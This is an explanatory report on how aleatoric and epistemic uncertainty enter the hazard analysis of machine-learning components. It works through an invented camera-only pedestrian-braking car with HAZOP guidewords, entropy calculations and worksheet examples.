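# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in the hazard analysis of machine-learning components

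## Background: learned components, hazards and two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are two reasons why a prediction can be wrong. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however well engineers train the model, because the inputs do not determine the answer. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. Risk analysts and structural engineers used this distinction before machine-learning researchers did. Safety engineers now also encounter it in cars, robots and medical devices that contain components whose behaviour is learned from data.

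Such a part is a *learned component*. Engineers can check the code of an ordinary braking controller against a written specification, but a learned component has no such document. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, says that the training examples are in effect the specification, and that it always has holes because nobody can collect an example of every possible image. The same report traces the errors of camera-based systems to two broad causes. First, the image can be ambiguous, especially when objects are distant, the light is low or the weather is bad. Second, training is never perfect, because the data have gaps, common cases outweigh rare ones, human labellers make mistakes, and the model may come to rely on an accidental cue. For example, one system for telling bears from dogs used the snow in the background.

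This report uses an invented example throughout, a car with only one camera, facing forward, and no radar. A neural network, the pedestrian detector, takes each image, draws boxes around the pedestrians it finds, and gives each box a score between 0 and 1. If a box lies in the car's path and its score passes a threshold, a controller applies the emergency brake. The manufacturer intends the system for urban roads at up to 50 km/h, by day and by night. Engineers call these intended conditions (road types, speeds, light, weather) the *operational design domain*.

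SMIRK, a research system that closely resembles the example, brakes for pedestrians on rural roads, though only in simulation. It uses radar to find an object ahead and a neural network on the camera image to decide whether the object is a pedestrian. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its code and full safety argument in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*.

### What hazard analysis asks

A *hazard* is a system state that can lead to harm. A car that fails to brake for a pedestrian is in such a state even if the pedestrian jumps clear. Engineers use hazard analysis to identify these states, their causes and their consequences before deciding on safeguards.

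The search identified two hazards for SMIRK. In the first, which Borg and colleagues call a missed pedestrian, the system does not brake when it should. They rated its severity very high, but they also rated its controllability high because the driver can still brake. The second is ghost braking, where the car brakes hard for something that is not a pedestrian. This can also kill, and the driver has practically no chance to counteract it. Both hazards also apply to the invented car, where lowering the detection threshold to miss fewer pedestrians will usually cause more ghost braking.

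Either hazard can occur without a broken part. The camera can work and the software can run exactly as written, and the car can still drive on towards someone. Traditional functional safety deals with malfunctions, while a companion automotive standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when the intended function is not good enough for the situation.

The *hazard and operability study*, or HAZOP, is one of the best-known ways of finding hazards. It began at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries in the 1960s (*Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis*, 2026), and engineers later adapted it from chemical plants to control systems. HAZOP is based on the idea that hazards arise from *deviations*, which are departures from the design intent.

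Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) break the procedure into four steps in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. The organisers first fix the scope and assemble a team of people who know the system. The team then divides the system into elements and looks for possible deviations in each one. Finally, it identifies the hazards, causes and mitigations for each deviation.

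The third step is where the method gets its grip. The team takes a parameter of the system and combines it with a *guideword*, a short prompt such as "no", "more" or "late". In a chemical plant, "temperature" and "more" give "temperature too high"; "flow" and "reverse" give product running backwards through the pipe. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, lists eleven guidewords adapted from the international standard IEC 61882. Several of them fit the output of the pedestrian detector without much forcing:

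| Guideword | Deviation of the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| No | A pedestrian stands in the road and the detector outputs no box |
| As well as | The detector finds the pedestrian and also outputs a box where nobody stands |
| Part of | Two people cross together and only one gets a box |
| Other than | The box lies around a traffic cone |
| More | The position of the box implies a greater distance than the real one |
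| Late | The box is correct but comes half a second after the pedestrian is in view |

At 50 km/h the car covers about seven metres in that half second, so "late" can be as bad as "no".

For each deviation, the team fills in a row of a worksheet. Guiochet's columns include possible causes, consequences, existing safeguards and required actions. The worksheet for SHARD, a variant for computer-based systems, has much the same layout. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies SHARD to a medical robot.

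The method has known weaknesses. Its results depend on who takes part and which parameters they choose. The number of possible deviations also grows quickly. Guiochet counts 54 for a single task of a walking-aid robot, from nine conditions and six guidewords. And although analysts can use a guideword to identify the deviation "no box", it doesn't help them explain why a neural network would produce it.

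Qi and colleagues tried to fix this last weakness. They ran the study on an underwater vehicle that uses a learned object detector to find its dock, and they covered three levels: the whole system, the process of collecting data and training, and the inside of the model. They also added guidewords, including "wrong", "incomplete" and "perturbed". Their table traces low prediction accuracy to causes such as mistaken or incomplete labels. This improves the column of causes, but it describes how a model can become poor in general, and an analyst examining one particular missed pedestrian needs a more specific explanation.

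### Two ways to miss a pedestrian

Suppose the deviation is "no", and two recordings show it.

In the first case, a person in dark clothes stands beyond the reach of the headlights at night, and the pixels where the person stands are practically the same as those of an empty road. If three in a hundred frames that look like this one contain a pedestrian, the best possible detector can only output a probability of 0.03. This uncertainty is aleatoric because more labelled night images would help the detector estimate that probability correctly but would never let it determine whether a pedestrian is present in a particular frame.

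In the second recording, made on a bright afternoon, someone crosses the road in an inflatable dinosaur costume. Any human can tell from the image that there is a person inside, but the detector fails because its training data contain no costumes. This uncertainty is epistemic, since retraining the detector with enough pictures of people in costumes should remove the error.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may assign a probability of one half to each answer in both cases. A dictionary would settle the meaning of the word but wouldn't help predict the coin toss.

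*Sources of Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) defines the two kinds of uncertainty more exactly, using the probability distribution of the true answer *Y* given the input *x* (here the image). There is aleatoric uncertainty if that distribution spreads over more than one value. All other uncertainty in the prediction counts as epistemic.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide that remainder again by comparing three predictors: the best conceivable rule for turning images into answers, the best rule that the chosen type of model can represent, and the rule that training actually produced. The gap between the first two comes from choosing the wrong type of model, and the gap between the last two comes from too little or poor data. Gruber and colleagues point out that people tend to assume the first gap is negligible for large neural networks, so in practice "epistemic"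 often means only "curable with more training data". This is roughly right for the costume. The aleatoric and epistemic parts together make up the *total uncertainty* of a prediction, although researchers dispute whether anyone can separate them cleanly.

### Where the terms come from

According to TU Delft's course page *Uncertainty Classification*, "aleatoric" comes from the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and "epistemic" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. Gruber and colleagues trace the pair to the history of probability. The philosopher Ian Hacking used the words in 1975 for two ideas of probability that competed between Pascal's time and Laplace's: the stable frequency of an event, and a degree of belief. Hora was among those who applied them to uncertainty in modelling, in 1996.

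*Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) is the standard reference in engineering reliability ("aleatory" is the engineers' usual spelling). It defines an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and as aleatory if the modeller does not. The classification therefore depends on what the engineer can change, including the sensors.

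*Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) uses a small calculation to show why structural engineers care about the distinction. A structure's strength follows a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and its load has mean 20 and standard deviation 4. The load exceeds the strength with a probability of about 0.0027, which reflects only aleatory uncertainty. But engineers have to estimate the means and standard deviations from limited data, so the failure probability is itself uncertain. Reporting only 0.0027 hides this epistemic uncertainty. Li and colleagues find that many authors still mix the two kinds of uncertainty, despite decades of theory.

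Machine-learning researchers adopted the distinction later. Hüllermeier and Waegeman cite 2014 work by Senge and colleagues on medical decisions, but the influential paper for deep learning and computer vision was Kendall and Gal's *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017). It opens with a fatal crash in May 2016, in which a driver-assistance system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. Kendall and Gal trained networks to label the pixels of street scenes and to estimate depth. The aleatoric estimate rose at the edges of objects and far from the camera, while the epistemic estimate rose on pixels that were hard to interpret. They argued that large datasets explain away most epistemic uncertainty, so aleatoric uncertainty is more useful to model in such settings. They also warned that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs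 outside the training data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's survey later set out the definitions for machine learning as a whole.

Safety engineers also use "epistemic" for their own ignorance. Leong, Kelly and Alexander (2017), in *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems*, are concerned with analysts who do not know whether some factor can cause an accident, or who have never thought of it. That gap is in the team's knowledge, whereas the costume is a gap in the detector's training. (Some writers have a third term, ontological uncertainty, for situations that nobody thought to include at all.)

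### Scores and how to judge them

An analyst cannot observe either kind of uncertainty directly, but has the numbers the model outputs and a few standard ways of judging them.

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class. The softmax function exponentiates these numbers and divides each result by the sum of the results, so that they are positive and add up to 1. The largest is the *softmax confidence*, which can be far from the probability that the classifier is right. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), a small network for reading handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% when given random noise.

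*Entropy* uses the whole distribution rather than only its highest probability. It is defined as $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$, and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For two classes, an even split gives 0.69 nats, a split of 90 to 10 gives 0.33, and certainty gives 0. The dark road, with its 3% chance of a pedestrian, gives only 0.13. The detector's uncertainty is therefore fairly low by this measure, but a driver would still take a 3% chance of hitting someone seriously.

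*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence should be correct. Guo and colleagues, in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), found the networks of their day poorly calibrated, and for years the usual complaint was overconfidence. But Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, in *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), found that the newer image classifiers they tested were underconfident on familiar kinds of images. Temperature scaling, a simple correction applied after training, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before the softmax. It cut the average calibration error of one of these classifiers from 0.094 to 0.016, but left another model worse calibrated on heavily corrupted images. A calibration test on clear daytime images is therefore weak evidence that a model will be well calibrated on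 a wet night.

The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well an uncertainty score ranks wrong predictions above correct ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A score can rank errors well and still be poorly calibrated. On a set of small colour photographs, Hendrycks and Gimpel's network had an average confidence of 80% on the images it got wrong, yet low confidence picked out the errors with an AUROC of 0.93. The AUROC also gives every error equal weight, whether the detector has missed a child in the road or a man on a balcony.

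An *out-of-distribution input* is one unlike those the model was trained on. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the phrase "out-of-distribution detection". An out-of-distribution input can still fall within the operational design domain, the conditions the manufacturer intended. The dinosaur, for example, is out of distribution even though it crosses an urban street in daylight, well inside that domain. The National Academies expect such inputs in any open environment and want every learned component to have a detector for them.

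With these tools, the analyst can return to the "no box" row of the worksheet and ask which kind of uncertainty is present in the recording. The analyst must then decide whether a high uncertainty score indicates a hazardous deviation, since a detector can be very unsure about a figure on a poster without causing harm, and what to do about it. More training images may help the detector recognize a person in a costume, but they will not make up for poor light on the road. A car that brakes at every doubtful frame would miss fewer pedestrians but would also brake when no one is there.

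## Deciding what counts as irreducible

Training on more night images would not help a detector find a person beyond the headlights, but a thermal camera, which forms its image from heat, might show that person clearly. The uncertainty is irreducible only for a car with one ordinary camera, which is the manufacturer's design choice. An analyst therefore has to specify the inputs, the type of model and the operating domain before calling any uncertainty irreducible.

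### A label the analyst chooses

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen made this argument for structural engineers. Because their definition depends on what the modeller can reduce, two competent engineers can label the same uncertainty differently if only one has a budget for new sensors. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen still consider the labels useful for identifying which uncertainties a project could reduce. Chabridon's lecture slides (2020) summarize their position as the view that the label depends more on the analyst's choice than on nature.

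People normally call the uncertainty in a coin toss aleatoric, but someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict the result better than chance. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* and conclude that the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on which experiments are available.

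Li and colleagues instead describe aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure itself, and epistemic uncertainty as belonging to the person who analyses it. The two views will usually sort uncertainties the same way for a finished bridge with a settled set of measurements, but not for a car whose sensors are still under discussion. In *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) add that there is a limit to what such choices can change, since in standard quantum mechanics no richer model can predict when an atom will decay. This limit hardly matters for the pedestrian detector. Some of the noise in a dark image has a quantum origin, but a larger lens collects more light and reduces its effect.

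Haußmann and colleagues also define aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible *given the model class*, the set of rules that the chosen type of model can represent. Suppose a team trains a small network on more and more night images until its error stops falling. Some of the remaining error may still be reducible, because a larger network might pick out a faint outline in the same pixels. Strictly speaking, that part of the error is epistemic, since the information was in the image. The team can't tell from the flat error curve alone whether a larger network would do better, so it needs to record which models it tried.

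### Shared ignorance makes errors coincide

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's second reason for caring about the label is that epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent on one another, and engineers who mislabel it may overlook the dependence. The two researchers demonstrate this for systems and for reliability over time.

Suppose the manufacturer adds a second camera and runs the same network on its images. The team does not know whether the training data covered pedestrians under large umbrellas well enough. Each camera misses 1% of these pedestrians if the coverage was adequate and 50% if it was not. The team gives inadequate coverage a probability of 10%, so the average miss probability for one camera is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059.

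Squaring that number suggests that both cameras miss the same person with a probability of about 0.0035. But a gap in the training data affects both cameras at once. Even if their misses are independent once the true miss rate is known, the probability that both miss is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025, about seven times higher. In general, if $\theta$ is the unknown miss rate,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

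The extra term is the variance of the team's belief about the miss rate. It disappears only if the team knows the rate. The same calculation applies to one camera on two trips, because a detector that has missed one person under an umbrella is more likely to miss the next.

A team that labelled the umbrella problem aleatoric and treated the cameras' errors as independent would claim a redundancy that the car does not have. Even aleatoric errors may not be independent, since one dark street can make both cameras fail. *Uncertainty Modeling for SysML v2* (2026), which concerns a language for describing engineered systems, similarly notes that redundant sensors only partly reduce uncertainty, because unexpected obstructions can block all of them together.

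The label also changes the range an analyst reports. The University of Waterloo's *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* warns that arbitrary labels can produce unexpected upper and lower bounds on a calculated probability. In the umbrella example, an analyst who treats the miss rate as epistemic reports that it is either 1% or 50%. An analyst who treats it as aleatoric averages over it and reports only 5.9%, omitting the possibility that the detector misses half of these people.

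### What a second sensor removes

Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that neither aleatoric nor epistemic uncertainty is absolute, because adding an input can move the boundary between them. In their example, two classes overlap when plotted along one feature, so no rule can separate them using that feature alone, but adding a second feature makes them separable.

Entropy gives the size of the effect. Let $Y$ be the answer (pedestrian or no pedestrian), $X$ the camera image and $S$ the reading of a second sensor. $H(Y \mid X)$ is the entropy that remains in the answer once the image is known, averaged over all images in the operating domain. The joint entropy of the answer and the second reading can be split in two ways:

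$$H(Y,S \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) + H(S \mid X,Y) = H(S \mid X) + H(Y \mid X,S).$$

Rearranging gives

$$H(Y \mid X) = H(Y \mid X,S) + \underbrace{H(S \mid X) - H(S \mid X,Y)}_{I(Y;S \mid X)}.$$

The last term is the information about the answer that the second sensor adds beyond what the camera supplies. It cannot be negative, because knowing the answer never makes the sensor's reading harder to predict on average. In *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition*, Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues (2025) use this result to argue against the common assumption that aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible. Adding a new kind of data reduces aleatoric uncertainty by exactly this amount, which can be zero.

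Take a dark street outside a concert hall just after a show, where the camera leaves an even guess about whether someone is in the road. The entropy is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. A thermal sensor gives the right answer 95% of the time, both when a pedestrian is there and when the road is empty. Since both answers were equally likely beforehand, whichever one the sensor indicates now has a probability of 0.95. The remaining entropy is

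$$-0.95 \ln 0.95 - 0.05 \ln 0.05 = 0.199 \text{ nats}.$$

By buying the sensor, the manufacturer could have removed 0.495 nats (calculated before rounding), or about 71%, of the uncertainty that the camera's designers could have called irreducible.

This holds on average, but the entropy of a single frame can rise. On the ordinary dark road, where three frames in a hundred contain a pedestrian, the entropy with the camera alone is 0.135 nats. If the same thermal sensor reports a person, the probability rises from 3% to 37% and the entropy of that frame rises to 0.66 nats. If it reports an empty road, the probability falls to 0.16% and the entropy to 0.012 nats. The average over both outcomes is 0.062 nats, less than half the original figure. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the example of a property sale that looks almost impossible until the model is told that the property is a Park Avenue penthouse.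 For a braking system the rise is welcome, since a 37% chance of hitting someone is a much stronger reason to slow down than a 3% chance.

*JUCAL* also warns that extra inputs can increase epistemic uncertainty. The car's detector would have to learn what dogs, warm engines and manhole covers look like in thermal images, and the manufacturer may have few such recordings.

### Measured effects of sensors and weather

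Hoarau and colleagues tested the idea on insects and on hospital patients. A model that used photographs and the place of collection identified the right one of ten insect classes 59.0% of the time after training on 20,000 insects. A model that used DNA reached 84.5% after training on only 1,000, so the first model's extra training data did not make up for its weaker input.

The hospital results are less clear-cut. The model had to identify eight diseases, first from basic records such as age, weight and blood pressure, then with laboratory tests added, and finally with microbiological cultures as well. The table gives the recall, the share of patients with a disease whom the model identified.

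| Disease | Basic record | With laboratory tests | With cultures too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcoholic cirrhosis | 1% | 59% | 62% |
| *E. coli* infection | 0% | 2% | 40% |
| Hypertension | 21% | 30% | 27% |
| Hyperlipidaemia | 77% | 66% | 67% |

Cultures matter a great deal for the infection and hardly at all for cirrhosis. The drops in recall in the last two rows do not contradict the equation, because it concerns the true probabilities. A trained model only approximates these, and its recall for one disease can fall while it improves on others. Brando, Serra and colleagues (2023), in *Standardizing the Probabilistic Sources of Uncertainty*, suggest using the relation in reverse, so that if aleatoric uncertainty dominates, the inputs probably omit something relevant. The hospital table shows that the next test on the list may not supply it.

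For cars, Ma, Liu and Li (2021), in *Perception Entropy*, calculated the entropy of an object's position given a set of sensors. With two LiDARs (laser scanners that measure distance) on a simulated bus, the entropy was 1.69 nats. Adding two cameras reduced it to 0.90, which under their formula shrinks the typical position error by about a third. These figures come from an older simulation and depend on an assumed relation between position error and detection accuracy. The calculation also ignores light and dust, so an analyst cannot use it to judge how much any of these sensors would help at night.

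Bad weather and damaged images have the opposite effect. In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a simulated driving system that estimates a variance for each part of its camera image. Severe low light raised the estimate to 7.1 times its value on clean images, severe motion blur to 29.1 times, and a colour shift to only 1.1 times. But Tao and colleagues had trained the variance to grow with the damage they added, so the ratios are evidence that a network can recognise a damaged image, not a measure of how much information about pedestrians the damage destroyed.

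Weather also changes scores that engineers treat as measures of epistemic uncertainty. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) used an ensemble (several models for the same task) and found the widest spread in its results when dense fog coincided with a low sun. This is plausible because fog both hides pedestrians and is rare in many training sets. An analyst who knows only that a missed pedestrian stood in fog cannot yet tell whether the miss reflects aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty.

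Weather can also make a second sensor less certain. In *Uncertainty-Encoded Multi-Modal Fusion for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023), LiDAR tended to be less certain in adverse weather, even about objects it had detected correctly. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) describes a different problem with a thermal drone detector. Its accuracy was competitive, but its variance estimate was a poor guide to which bounding boxes were misplaced, perhaps because thermal images have so little texture. The concert-hall calculation assumed that someone had measured the 95%, and a manufacturer would have to measure it on real streets.

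### Changing the operating domain

The manufacturer could also leave the car as it is and exclude unlit roads from the operational design domain. Suppose these roads make up a tenth of driving time and leave 0.693 nats per frame, while lit roads leave 0.02. The average over the whole domain is then 0.087 nats. Excluding the unlit roads would lower it to 0.02, while buying the thermal sensor instead would lower it to 0.038, if the sensor adds no information on lit roads.

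The exclusion looks better than the sensor on paper, but it doesn't make the camera's images clearer or change the network. If a street lamp fails and the car keeps driving, the network still has only even odds of guessing correctly from the camera image. The exclusion reduces risk only if something keeps the system from operating in the dark, so the analyst has to examine that mechanism too.

The domain also affects the uncertainty of an individual image. Given the same black pixels, the chance of a pedestrian is 3% on an average dark road and 50% outside the concert hall. If the detector receives no map or location, its best estimate is an average over all the places where the manufacturer lets it operate, weighted by how often such an image occurs in each. A map would be another input, and the entropy equation applies to it as it does to a thermal sensor.

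Poor results outside the training conditions do not show that the uncertainty in a domain is irreducible. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) tested detectors trained in clear daytime conditions. Their performance on pedestrians typically fell by less than 15% in fog and snow, with larger losses in rain and at night. In several cases the loss for trucks exceeded 80%. Since the detectors were not trained on these conditions, part of the loss is probably epistemic, and suitable training images might recover it without changing the domain.

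### Resolution, frame rate and labels

Teams easily forget that resolution is an input choice, because the camera stays the same. With a camera 1,920 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view, a person half a metre wide at 50 metres is about 17 pixels wide in the image. With a 120-degree lens, the same person is between five and six pixels wide. The wide lens captures more of the nearby pavement, so neither lens is better everywhere. Ma and colleagues gave extra weight to distant objects and still found only a small difference in entropy, 2.006 against 2.024 nats.

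Software can also discard detail. Tao and colleagues reduced their camera images from 480 × 800 pixels to 160 × 704 before passing them to the network. No processing step can add information about the answer, so the answer's entropy given the reduced image is at least as high as its entropy given the original. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the extreme case, in which removing part of an image makes two separate classes overlap. An analyst who writes "camera" in the worksheet should say whether this means the image at the lens or the image entering the network.

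Frame rate matters for a similar reason. A child who has just gone behind a parked van is hidden in the current frame but visible in the frame from a second earlier. Uncertainty about the child's presence is aleatoric for a detector that takes one frame at a time, but a detector that takes a sequence also has the earlier frame as input. At ten frames per second and 50 km/h, the car travels 1.4 metres between images, and a lower rate leaves longer gaps without information.

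Changing how a label is defined can change which uncertainty counts as irreducible, even if the hardware stays the same. The question "Is a person in the road?" has a nearly certain answer on a clear afternoon, but "Will this person be in the road in two seconds?" remains uncertain even with a perfect image. Annotators will also disagree about borderline cases, such as someone pushing a bicycle, until the labelling manual settles the matter. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* treats such disagreement as aleatoric uncertainty, using CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs that comes with the proportion of people who chose each label. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) likewise lists annotation errors and ambiguity as sources of aleatoric uncertainty, alongside weather and sensor precision. It notes that detectors at the time estimated it only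 as a whole. A team cannot tell from such an estimate whether to improve the lens or the labelling manual.

Agreement among annotators can be worse than disagreement. Annotators who see only the camera images of the dark road will all label it empty, even in frames where someone was standing there. A network trained on these labels will learn to classify such frames as empty, with an estimated aleatoric uncertainty close to zero where the danger is greatest. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, argues that whatever an analysis leaves out does not widen its error bars, because it never enters the calculation. The team needs another source of ground truth for night scenes, such as a thermal recording or a test dummy in a known position.

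### What to write down before estimating

The analyst should complete the following record before anyone calculates an uncertainty score. If a row changes later, the classification needs another look.

| Item | Entry for the invented car |
|---|---|
| Question | Is any part of a person in the car's path at the moment of the image? |
| Source of the labels | Several annotators per image, with every vote on file; thermal recordings or test dummies for night scenes |
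| Inputs | One forward camera, single frames, image size at the entrance to the network; no radar, thermal sensor or map |
| Model class | Type and size of the network, and any larger ones the team has tried |
| Operating domain | Urban roads up to 50 km/h, day and night, including unlit streets; share of driving time in each condition |
| Changes still possible | Sensors, lenses and training data that the manufacturer could still add before release, with their cost |
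| Shared unknowns | Gaps in training or knowledge that affect several components, successive frames or every car in the fleet |

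## Writing uncertainty into the hazard analysis worksheet

Once the inputs, model class and operating domain are recorded, the analyst can add a column to the HAZOP worksheet for the kind of uncertainty behind each deviation. Many detectors report their uncertainty along with a class, position, distance and time, and the car may act on that number. Suppose the invented car brakes gently whenever the reported uncertainty about the road ahead exceeds a limit. The analyst should then also list the reported uncertainty as an output, which can be too low, too high, late or missing.

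### Choosing guidewords

Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, went back to the classical guidewords because later variants for computer systems suit simple data, such as single numbers, but camera images are much richer. They use "reverse" for a wrong sign, such as when a pedestrian seems to walk towards the car instead of away from it. They dropped "before" and "after" and added "intermittent" for an object the system finds, loses and finds again.

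"Intermittent" comes from experience. In the seconds before an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, its software repeatedly reclassified her and discarded the history of her movement each time. An analyst whose list contained only "no" might have overlooked this failure, because the software had detected an object.

A deviation also needs to be defined against a stated intended behaviour. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) gives a usable example: when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near it, in their correct position, under a listed set of camera conditions. A "late" detection is then one made when the car is closer than 50 metres.

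Such an intent is harder to write for reported uncertainty. On the dark road the correct entropy is 0.13 nats, and "less" means anything below that. Epistemic uncertainty has no comparable reference value, since nobody can say how high a detector's score should be for a dinosaur costume. The team can at least require higher scores for kinds of image left out of training than for familiar ones.

The guideword "no" covers the case where a detector draws no box around a person. If the detector attaches uncertainty scores only to its boxes, the person it misses has no score either. The gentle-braking rule therefore needs a score for every region of the road ahead, including those that look empty.

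### A worksheet for the pedestrian detector

| Output | Guideword | Deviation | Cause | Kind of uncertainty | Would a score reveal it? | Effect on the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | No | No box around a person on an unlit road | The person stands beyond the headlights | Aleatoric | Weakly: 0.13 nats at best, near zero if annotators labelled such frames empty | Drives on |
| Class | Other than | Box around a life-size photograph on the back of a bus | Few such advertisements in the training images | Epistemic | Possibly, if the models in an ensemble disagree | Brakes hard for nobody |
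| Class | Intermittent | Box around someone pushing a bicycle comes and goes | Annotators disagreed about such people | Aleatoric until the labelling manual settles the question | Probably | Brakes late or in bursts |
| Position | Part of | Box covers only a child's arm and ends short of the car's path | A parked van hides the rest of the child | Aleatoric for single frames | Possibly, if the detector reports a variance for the edges of the box | Brakes late |
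| Distance | More | A child 20 metres away seems to be 31 metres away | The training images show mostly adults | Epistemic | Doubtful: the estimate can be stable and wrong | Brakes late |
| Time | Late | Correct box arrives after half a second | An overloaded computer holds frames in a queue | Neither | No, but a check of time stamps would | Travels seven metres further before braking |
| Reported epistemic uncertainty | Less | No box around the dinosaur costume, and a low score | Every model in the ensemble lacks the same images | Epistemic | No: the score itself is wrong | Drives on without slowing |
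| Reported aleatoric uncertainty | More | High score for an empty, well-lit, wet street | The network has seen few wet streets and overestimates what reflections hide | Epistemic | No, but a comparison with recorded outcomes would | Brakes gently for nobody |

The distance row assumes that the detector estimates distance from height in the image. Such a detector would report a child 1.1 metres tall at 20 metres as an adult 1.7 metres tall at 20 × 1.7 / 1.1 = 31 metres. Suppose the controller brakes fully at a reported distance of 15 metres. At 50 km/h, with a deceleration of 8 m/s², the car needs about 12 metres to stop, so 15 metres would be enough if the report were correct. But the child is only 9.7 metres away when braking starts, and the car hits the child at about 22 km/h.

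Analysts can easily get the direction of such an effect wrong. In Molloy and McDermid's tables for a radar-based emergency brake, one row gives early braking as the consequence of an overstated distance, but a later row correctly lists an overstated distance as a cause of late braking. Working through one numerical case per row catches this kind of mistake.

The "late" row shows why the uncertainty column must allow the entry "neither". Neither a better camera nor more training images would shorten the queue. For causes in the camera, Shahbeigi and colleagues list 22 factors in five groups, including lens scratches, low light and distortion by the windscreen. They leave out factors that only change the frame rate or drop frames, because these do not alter the content of an image. That suits their purpose, but a team that copied the list would miss some likely causes of lateness.

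A camera fault can cause either kind of uncertainty. The uncertainty is aleatoric if a scratch hides a pedestrian, and epistemic if the pedestrian is still visible but the scratch makes the image unlike any in training. The last row of the worksheet also involves both kinds. The network has to learn how much a wet street hides, so an error in its aleatoric estimate can have an epistemic cause.

### When the reported uncertainty is wrong

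True and reported uncertainty can each be high or low, which gives four cases.

| True uncertainty | Reported uncertainty | Example | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | A pedestrian in ordinary clothes at noon | Brakes as designed |
| Low | High | The empty, wet street | Brakes gently without need |
| High | High | An unlit street where the detector reports doubt | Slows down and gains time |
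| High | Low | The dinosaur costume, with a confident "empty road" | Drives on at full speed |

The last case is usually the most dangerous because every safeguard that depends on the score stays off at the same time. The gentle brake does not engage and the driver gets no warning. If the manufacturer collects doubtful frames for retraining, it will miss this one, so the gap, which every car in the fleet shares, may survive into the next version of the detector.

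Mislabelled dark frames can produce the same case with aleatoric uncertainty, but that fault is easier to find in principle, because the team can count the pedestrians in thermal recordings and compare the count with the reported probabilities. It can't make this comparison for costumes that nobody thought to put in the test set.

Confident errors are common enough to plan for. Molloy and McDermid note that learned models are often overconfident on inputs that were rare in training. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports that confidence in high-risk and unsafe answers stayed above 80% even when the models had clean evidence. For almost every model, confidence in dangerous wrong answers was indistinguishable from confidence in correct ones. The percentage does not apply to a camera, but the last row of the table shows the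 same pattern.

The newer image classifiers that Hekler and colleagues tested had the opposite problem and were underconfident on familiar images. In the invented car, this would cause some unnecessary gentle braking, which is mostly a nuisance. If the controller braked hard whenever confidence was low, the ranking could change, because a driver can hardly counteract ghost braking. A detector that is confident about an unfamiliar input may also be right, for instance when it detects a person in a new style of coat.

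### Uncertain outputs and hazardous ones

A worksheet row counts as a hazard because of what the car does, regardless of how uncertain the model is. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review on robots and vehicles, points out that a model's confidence describes its internal computation and does not guarantee that an action is safe. Uncertainty does not by itself make an action unsafe, either. The detector may be completely unsure whether a figure on a balcony is a person or a statue, but the car can drive past safely in either case.

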